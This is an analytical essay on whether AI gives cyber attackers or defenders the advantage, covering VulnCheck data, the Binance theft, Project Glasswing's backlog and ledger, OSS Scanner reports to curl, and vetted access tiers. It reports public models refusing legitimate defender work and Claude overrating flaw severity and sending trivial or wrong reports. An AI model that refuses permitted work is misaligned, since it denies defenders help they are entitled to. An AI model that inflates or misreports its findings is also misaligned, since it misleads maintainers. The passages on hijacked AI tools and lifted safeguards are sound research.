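Hutchins is more persuasive about defence, where he argues that detecting intruders faster is not enough. An organisation also has to contain them, and containment often waits for several departments to agree on what to switch off. If that takes 30 minutes and the average breakout takes 29, even an instant alert comes too late. Companies sell AI agents to replace the analysts who sort through alerts, on the grounds that only AI can keep up with AI, but faster sorting does not remove this delay. Hutchins would rather remove opportunities in advance, for instance by not leaving administrators' passwords where an intruder can collect them. He and the NCSC disagree about how much attackers have changed, but they recommend much the same response.

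Data on vulnerabilities also give some reason to doubt that AI helps attackers more. The security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them by the end of June 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this rate, 1.3%, is about the same as the rate for all flaws. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concluded that advanced models were for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

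The finding is good evidence against the fear that each flaw found by AI would soon lead to an attack. It is much weaker evidence about attackers' own use of AI. Garrity took his sample from records of flaws that researchers had attributed to AI, and criminals who find a zero-day with a model do not report how they found it. Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found. Many of the flaws in the sample were also recent, so attackers had had little time to use them.

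Poireault reported that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That was about as many as before, although the number of new CVEs had risen and a constant rate of exploitation would therefore have produced more exploited flaws. Attackers did seem to be taking less time to exploit the flaws they reached after 31 days. Among all the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

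### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

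AI's involvement in one of the largest thefts of the year is not by itself evidence that AI favours attackers, because the tool belonged to the victim, Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

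Whether the theft counts as an AI-enabled attack depends on how much the hijacked tool contributed. If it gave the thieves access they could not otherwise have got, it contributed materially, regardless of who owned it. If they could have reached the money through an employee's account instead, AI changed the route but perhaps not the result. The sum stolen is not evidence either way, because it reflects how much Binance held rather than how hard the money was to reach.

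The theft is better evidence that organisations create new weaknesses when they adopt AI, a risk that neither side of the argument about faster attackers has made central. Garrity's data also suggest this risk, since they include attacks on AI agents, tools for building models and software that automates office work. The NCSC expects AI tools inside critical infrastructure to give attackers new openings. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders who install such tools add to N while they search for existing flaws.

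The NCSC's November post is mainly concerned with attacks on ordinary organisations that need few resources to carry out. The example of a well-resourced group that could spend months on one rich target is also weak evidence about such attacks.

### Measures that could settle the question

Attack counts cannot show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, when 1,831 attacks were reported, of which 337 needed the agency's help and 80 were nationally significant. That period ended just before the rise that the agency later described. Later figures would also be hard to interpret. When attacks become easier to attempt, attackers attempt more of them, so the count can rise even while defenders stop a larger share. If a criminal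 replaces a script with an AI agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total number of attacks does not. Noisy agents are also easier to notice than careful people, so some of any increase may come from more attacks being noticed.

A high count of discovered flaws doesn't show how many remain, because defenders could have found nearly all of them or barely started. The overlap between searches is more informative. If a program has N flaws and two independent teams find A and D of them, the teams should have about A × D/N in common, so the overlap gives an estimate of N. If each team finds 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the program probably has about 100. If only five are the same, the total is closer to 500. Teams that use similar AI models will overlap more than this calculation assumes, so it would underestimate how many flaws remain.

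After a zero-day attack, investigators could run the AI models that defenders had at the time on the vulnerable version of the program to see whether they find the same flaw. If the models usually find it, searching earlier could have prevented the attack. If they usually miss it, attackers have an advantage in finding flaws.

For attacks on known weaknesses, the most useful measure would be the share of attempts that succeed against organisations with similar defences, tracked over several years. Researchers would also need to compare what each success cost the attacker with what the defences cost the victim. Red teams can measure some of this if they attack defended networks and record their spending. Inside an organisation, the equivalent comparison is between breakout time and the time from first alert to containment.

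Few figures help answer this question. One of VulnCheck's comes closest, because it compares the timing of attackers and defenders on the same flaws. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 28.9% were exploited on or before the day they were published in 2025, compared with 23.4% in the first half of 2026. That is a small improvement for defenders, but the data end in June, more than two months before the NCSC began to see a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

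## What happens between finding a flaw and installing the fix?

After a defender finds a flaw, attackers can still exploit it until everyone who runs the software has installed a fix. Getting from discovery to an installed fix takes seven steps, usually done by different people. AI has so far sped up the first step much more than the others. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, because the company also scans open-source software itself and publishes counts for most of the steps.

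### From discovery to installation

| Step | Who does it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher or an AI model | Very little, now that models search quickly |
| Triage | The finder, or a security firm the finder hires | Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw |
| Private report | The finder | Maintainers have limited time to read and answer |
| Patch | The maintainer, or the company that owns the code | The change must not break anything else |
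| Release | The same people, then every company that builds the code into a product | Testing and release schedules |
| CVE record | A body that issues the numbers, usually at the developer's request | Rising numbers of submissions |
| Installation | Each organisation that uses the software | Downtime, testing and too few staff |

A model that searches for flaws produces candidates, which Anthropic defines in *About this dashboard* (2026) as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that its Claude models report, before anyone has checked them. The company passes some of these to six outside security firms. According to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers.

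By 2 November 2026, maintainers had received 5,087 reports from the programme and responded to 3,635 of them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

An open-source patch often has to pass through other companies before it reaches users. Microsoft builds its Edge browser on the open-source Chromium code, for example, so it has to pass on Chromium's fixes as well as release its own. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, counted 360 Chromium flaws in that month's update, on top of 204 others that Microsoft patched.

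Administrators use CVE records to learn which of their products need a patch. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish a security advisory, and some fix flaws without one. Maintainers who want a CVE record face a long queue. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Forkast.

Anthropic does not track installation. It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix.

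### Why the backlog grows

If models find *a* candidate flaws per day and people can check *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* per day whenever *a* is greater than *c*. The quality of the candidates doesn't change this, because reviewers have to spend time on real flaws as well as false ones.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total of vulnerability candidates rose by 11,813 between early September and 2 November, to 37,966. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, an increase of 1,368. VulnCheck's September total seems to come from the same August update, so both increases cover about 68 days. On average, the models added about 174 candidates a day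 and the firms reviewed about 20, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from roughly 21,000 to 31,600.

Anthropic has sent 3,225 unreviewed findings straight to maintainers, which leaves about 28,000 for the firms to review. At 20 a day, that would take almost four years, even if the models found nothing more. More accurate findings would hardly help, because the firms already confirm 94.2% of the candidates they review. If every candidate were real, they would confirm only about one more flaw a day.

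Hiring more reviewers would help, but much of the backlog would then move to the maintainers. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By 2 November it showed 629, so maintainers were patching about three a day.

Reviewers can't be sure of taking the most dangerous flaws first, which makes a long backlog worse. Anthropic prioritises flaws of high and critical severity, but Claude makes the first assessment and often rates flaws too highly. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Reviewers who follow Claude's ratings will spend part of their time on minor flaws while serious ones wait.

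### What the Glasswing figures count

VulnCheck also found that the number of findings marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since September, to 217. Garrity, who wrote both of its analyses, said this looked like "a staggering failure". In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic expected people to trust it while withholding the details.

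Anthropic had acknowledged in May that progress, once limited by how quickly flaws could be found, now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Garrity agrees that this work still needs people. He and the company disagree about how much the programme has achieved, partly because the totals measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose software |
|---|---|---|
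| Over 10,000 (May) | High- and critical-severity flaws | Glasswing partners' |
| 23,019 (May) | Candidates | Open source |
| At least 129,000 (October) | Verified flaws of any severity, from a survey of some partners | Glasswing partners' |
| 5,500 (October) | Verified flaws of any severity | Open source |
| 37,966 (November) | Candidates | Open source |
| 6,009 (November) | Candidates that outside firms confirmed | Open source |
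| 5,087 (November) | Findings reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | Open source |
| 629 (November) | Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | Open source |
| 217 (November) | Entries marked as fixed in the public ledger | Open source |

The partners' May figure covers only serious flaws found in about a month, while the October figure covers flaws of every severity found from April to July, so the thirteenfold difference between them does not measure growth. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that developers and reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined 129,000 and 5,500 flaws as high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. This extrapolation is rough, since the partners who answered may have found more flaws than those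 who did not.

Anthropic's public count of 37,966 includes none of the partners' flaws. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, outsiders can measure only the open-source scanning, and a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own product and quietly patches never enters the count. KIberblick concluded that VulnCheck's criticism was partly sound and partly based on a misreading.

The figure of 217 fixes is the main example. The ledger is a separate list of 7,349 findings, and Anthropic reveals the project behind each finding only when that finding's disclosure window closes. In September, Garrity could count the projects behind the fixed entries, which suggests that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed only after its window closes. If so, the increase of 15 is the number of fixes that became public, while maintainers released about 208. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large, infrequent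 batches, so changes between two dates don't reliably show how fast the work is going.

In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that repeats another of its own, and the November update marked many of these at once. VulnCheck also cited the rise in duplicates, from two in September to 1,654, as evidence that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The count doesn't measure that, but the concern is still reasonable, because in September Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

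He was also right to question the true positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that the firms confirm. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, so it does not show how many useful reports the programme produces. The rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2% between the two updates, but the total number of rejected candidates fell from 432 to 367. New reviews cannot reduce that total, so at least part of the improvement came from changing earlier verdicts or removing earlier findings.

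Anthropic keeps flaws secret because publishing them before users have a patch would help attackers. Its ledger is a partial substitute for disclosure. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The partners' 129,000 flaws have no such ledger, so Schneier's objection applies most strongly to that figure, which is the largest.

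Even with the counts separated, fixes lag far behind reports. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the open-source findings reported to them, up from 6% in May, when the open-source security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's first figures of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Some of the newer reports are less than 90 days old.

Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers owning the code. Owners can fix a flaw without first persuading a volunteer in another organisation to read a report.

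### Sending unreviewed reports to maintainers

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which periodically scans projects that sign up and sends the results to their maintainers without review by Anthropic's human reviewers.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of Anthropic's scanner. They judged that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the scanner's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included an exploit that let an engineer verify the flaw immediately.

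The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had a less happy experience. They joined in late October, and on 5 November an email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. VulnCheck reported four days later that, of 34 published reports, the maintainers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the project's verdicts on all 45:

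| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's outside firms confirm 94.2%. The rates differ partly because Anthropic's includes real bugs that a project wouldn't consider security problems. Of the curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem of some kind. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. Claude was evidently good at finding mistakes in curl's code but poor at judging whether they mattered for security.

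Poor judgement of that kind creates extra work for the recipient. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained that the reports were far too long and mostly described problems that no user had ever encountered. His team still dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in about two weeks. He welcomed the help, but said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

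The scanner suits a project like curl, which has people who can respond to reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as being for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Other projects have to stay with the slower, reviewed reports. Opt-in scanning therefore saves time for maintainers who already have some to spare, but does little for the software with the fewest maintainers. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI developers should do more, because their models now find flaws faster than anyone can triage them.

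### The patch wave

Organisations that install patches also face a backlog. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. There were about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the monthly record was about 490.

Mythos cannot be the only cause. Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, made a similar count for twenty companies and found that the rise had already begun in February. Epoch AI adds that more people may be looking for bugs. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs across all publishers by 9 November, whereas Forkast had cited projections of just over 60,000 for the whole year. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, though that figure excludes flaws that partners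 found with Mythos and published under their own names.

CVE counts are also an imperfect measure of the number of flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE numbers for one finding in the FreeBSD operating system, and some patched flaws have no number. A higher count does not mean that software has become less safe, since many of the flaws had been there for years.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave" as AI quickly exposes decades of insecure and outdated code. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the agency advised organisations to update internet-facing systems first, automate updates where they can, and prepare to patch more often. It also warned that some old technology may no longer be usable if nobody can secure it.

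It makes sense to patch internet-facing systems first because no organisation can install every fix at once and attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 flaws it attributed to Anthropic. The other 440 were not necessarily harmless, since defenders may have patched some of them before attackers could exploit them.

### How a patch helps attackers

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed, and work out what mistake the change corrects. They can then attack anyone who has not installed the patch.

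One flaw on Anthropic's dashboard was in NSS, a library that Firefox uses for secure connections. When two computers connect, they can agree on optional features called extensions. NSS had room for 22 extensions, but a connection could involve 23, and the extra one overflowed the space. Any fix has to change or check that limit, so someone who reads the fix learns what kind of message to send to an unpatched system.

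Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before they release the version that contains it. AI models make this code easier to study, so attackers can examine patches that were once too obscure to be worth an expert's time. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the median time from public disclosure to a usable exploit was 771 days in 2018 and has fallen sharply since. An organisation that is slow to install updates can be in more danger just after a patch appears than before.

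### Shorter or longer disclosure periods

The finder of a flaw usually waits no more than 90 days before publishing the details, which puts pressure on the developer to fix it. If a patch comes sooner, the convention is to publish about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it.

AI has strengthened the argument for shorter periods of secrecy. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so other people, including criminals, may find a flaw while the first finder keeps it secret. Each extra week of secrecy therefore protects users less, because more attackers may already know about the flaw. VulnCheck gave the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The security company AISLE had found that flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

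Maintainers have good reason to want more time. Some told Anthropic that they were short of capacity and asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. A maintainer who fixed serious flaws one at a time, at the average of two weeks each, would finish six in 90 days. Publishing a seventh on schedule would reveal it to attackers before users had a patch.

A flaw that attackers could easily find and use needs a fast fix and perhaps an early warning, while a minor one can wait, so a single deadline suits neither. The rules have started to vary in this way. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner carry no 90-day limit, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding and notifies the maintainers. The curl project goes further and handles minor vulnerabilities in public from the start, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This works only if the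 maintainers judge severity well, since a serious flaw mislabelled as minor would be visible to everyone before it had a patch.

Changing the deadlines would not shorten the largest delay in Glasswing's open-source work. The deadlines start when maintainers hear about a flaw, and about 28,000 candidate flaws have not yet been reported to them. The 45-day delay has also lost some of its value, because an attacker with a capable model can learn much from the patch itself. Faster installation would protect users in both cases.

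### Tested patches and fewer duplicates

A report with a working patch could save maintainers much of the work. Several of curl's 45 reports included a patch. Stenberg found some of these almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the long report and write the fix. The report he called completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

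Testing can catch many bad patches. The finder can check that the exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one, and that the program still passes its existing tests. But if a model works from a wrong assumption about what the program should do, it may write a test that confirms its mistake. Tested patches should help most with clear-cut errors such as the one in NSS, and least where the maintainer has to decide what behaviour is correct.

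Automatically removing duplicates has fewer drawbacks and seems overdue given Glasswing's figures. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by October. By 2 November the company counted only 3,225, because it had removed many that repeated its other findings. The difference is close to the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, so perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports sent to maintainers were repeats.

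Software cannot always recognise a duplicate. Grouping findings by the line of code where the program crashed is unreliable, because one flaw can cause crashes in many places and different flaws can cause crashes in the same place. The location listed for one finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, is a file in the testing tool, where many unrelated flaws would show up too. If a filter wrongly merges two flaws, the maintainer may fix one and never hear of the other. It is safer to send suspected duplicates together in one report and let the maintainer separate them.

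No filter at Anthropic could have caught the OpenSSL duplicate, because the other report came from AISLE. To catch duplicates like that, someone has to see every finder's reports, which is one of the main arguments for a clearinghouse.

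## Who should get the most capable models first?

Defenders need weeks or months to get from discovering a flaw to installing the fix, so a capable model helps them most if they have it before attackers do. Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to capable models than other users get. A developer that does this has to choose which defenders come first and how long everyone else waits.

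### Three approaches and four schemes

The loosest approach, "promote access", makes a model widely available and encourages defenders to use it, for example with discounts or early trials. "Manage access" means checking who users are and giving different groups different capabilities. Under "deny by default", only a few chosen defenders get the model, and in the extreme case nobody outside the developer and the government does.

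Developers should take stricter approaches with more dangerous models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, rates models' hacking skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). A model's score may vary by task, and the developer should go by the highest one, since an attacker would use the model for whatever it does best.

How much access a defender should get also depends on its maturity and its importance. A mature organisation has good security and staff who can put the model to use, and an important one has many people or other organisations depending on it. Apple and Microsoft are both, so they are obvious candidates for early access. A hospital or water company is important but may lack the staff to run the model and the security to keep thieves from using it. It may gain more from a security firm that uses the model on its behalf. Few people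 depend directly on any one independent researcher, but researchers can use the model well, and their findings protect everyone who runs the software they study.

Four example schemes combine these considerations in different ways:

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote access | Many start-ups and established suppliers | Build security products for operators such as energy companies |
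| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage access | Many vetted researchers | Find flaws and write test exploits, which the model refuses to do for other users |
| Rapid response force | Manage access | A small group of major software and security companies | Find flaws before release, speed up patches and detect intruders |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by default | Only the developer or a government | Imitate a state's attack on a defender's systems and report the weaknesses |

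Strict limits on access can leave excluded defenders unprepared if attackers steal a withheld model, build an equivalent or wait for an open-weight one. A testing service gives these defenders some of the model's benefit without access to the model itself.

### Vetted access in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of vetted access for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic went much further in April, when it said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave 11 outside partners access to the model: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware companies Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase;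 and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Members could use Mythos for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Glasswing began as a rapid response force, and its membership was almost small enough to count as deny by default.

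On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

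Many defenders meanwhile met high refusal rates when they asked public models for help with legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded in August with two levels of access, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

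The two levels differ greatly for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters removed under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference because the general model's training still led it to refuse.

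Anthropic moved to a similar system in October. It had already begun offering reduced safeguards to vetted security professionals on its less capable models, and it now extended this to Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
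| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. The US government helps review every new application for that tier, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify.

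The Hacker News reported the results of testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks under different access tiers. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Preventing misuse of Red Team Access for such tasks therefore depends on vetting users rather than on filters.

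### What early access changed

Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure whether early access helps. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The 13 were Anthropic, the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic's terms excluded all Chinese firms from the programme throughout.

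His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products in a month, the estimated effect of access is:

(change in average log(1 + N) at Glasswing firms) − (change in average log(1 + N) at Chinese firms)

The logarithm makes this a comparison of proportional growth, which matters because a Glasswing firm typically discloses far more flaws than a Chinese one. Adding 1 lets Mosk include months with no disclosed flaws. The estimate is right only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

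The difference was 0.784, a factor of about 2.2, so Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or by about 36 flaws per firm per month from an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous level. The increase extended well beyond mistakes that crash a program, which are the easiest for AI to confirm. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

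Mosk checked the comparison by repeating it as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China shows a smaller rise, about 40%, with more uncertainty. But it covers only the first two months, because some of those firms may have joined in June, and the early effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller.

Some of the increase may have had little to do with Mythos. At the average firm, published finds by its own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, but that accounts for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of the extra ones came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of those people may have worked for other Glasswing partners. Others may have used public models, in which case part of the estimated effect is due to AI in general. The finds by the firms' own teams are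 better evidence of Mythos's effect.

Fixes did not slow down. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% in how quickly Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them to software companies. The main Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. Mosk could observe only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed, so these results are compatible with the long queue for patches in Glasswing's open-source work. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the 13 firms' extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month.

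The effect on attackers is harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6% even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established" and attributes it to the rise in disclosures.

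His result is still mildly reassuring. Publishing twice as many flaws could have given attackers twice as many openings, but he found no sign that they used the extra ones. He could have missed a moderate change in either direction because the counts are small. It may also be too early to see a benefit, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Glasswing began.

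Large companies pay outside researchers to find flaws through bug bounty programmes. After Glasswing launched, these researchers had to compete with company teams that used Mythos, and they changed where they looked. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were no more likely to stop work. Glasswing may therefore have indirectly helped firms that had no access, though not by much. The 981 researchers who had mostly searched Glasswing firms' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and some of that fall may continue an earlier decline.

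Mosk's study can't show how many flaws remain, because he sees only those that firms disclosed. He also doesn't observe whether users installed the patches. His main comparison is with firms that had other AI tools, so it measures the advantage of Mythos over those tools and is weak evidence of the value of AI as a whole.

### Who decides who is protected

Glasswing lets Anthropic, a private company, decide whose software gets the best protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the choice, since Glasswing members become paying customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also got a tool that their smaller competitors did not.

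However, somebody had to choose, and no public body was ready to do so in April. Anthropic's first choices were also easy to defend. Fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the patch, so a small group of members can benefit billions of people. Almost everyone else would have been worse off if access had been given by lottery or queue, even though that would have been fairer to applicants.

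This defence weakens as the programme grows. Outsiders cannot check whether about 150 unnamed organisations meet the standard of 100 million people affected. The October rules are better on this point because they state what evidence each kind of applicant needs, and they let those who fail reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still judges the second application, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April, the company suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for such work.

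### Countries and firms left out

Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a company instead of a government. Those firms still have AI, since China has its own capable models, but the gap between those models and Mythos Preview was wide. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 21.4.

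Exclusion also affects people in other countries. Attackers take over large numbers of routers and cameras from firms such as Tenda and TOTOLINK and use them in networks of infected devices. An attack on a hospital in Ireland may come through a Chinese router in someone's home, however well the hospital secures its own software.

Admitting Chinese manufacturers would also be dangerous, because Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. The state would learn of a manufacturer's findings before most users had a patch. Other defenders could instead search the same products with a capable model and report flaws to the manufacturer. The two-day rule would still apply to those reports, but the manufacturer would not have the model, and the finder could choose which flaws to report first.

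For small firms in countries that Anthropic does serve, the obstacle is more often proving their competence. To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without recognised accreditation or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services and recent evidence of client work. Individuals can't apply for that tier, but OpenAI lets approved individuals use Daybreak Red.

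Small organisations may not need access to the most capable models if they can get the results. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described how business customers could have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, without being able to use the model for anything else. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This is close to the accelerator scheme, and it suits an organisation with two IT staff far better than having to apply for access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* likewise describes subsidised access for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

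Independent researchers need more than the model's results, because their work often depends on asking unexpected questions. A researcher may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the tests of Defense Access suggest that Anthropic's safeguards would often interfere. Restricting researchers also harms everyone else, because researchers look for flaws in software whose owners have neither the model nor a security team.

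### Stolen accounts

Each organisation given access is another route by which attackers could reach the model. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance per month, a figure invented for illustration, of letting an attacker use its account. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one account is misused this way in a given month is about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. At any plausible rate, a programme with thousands of members should expect attackers to gain access to some accounts.

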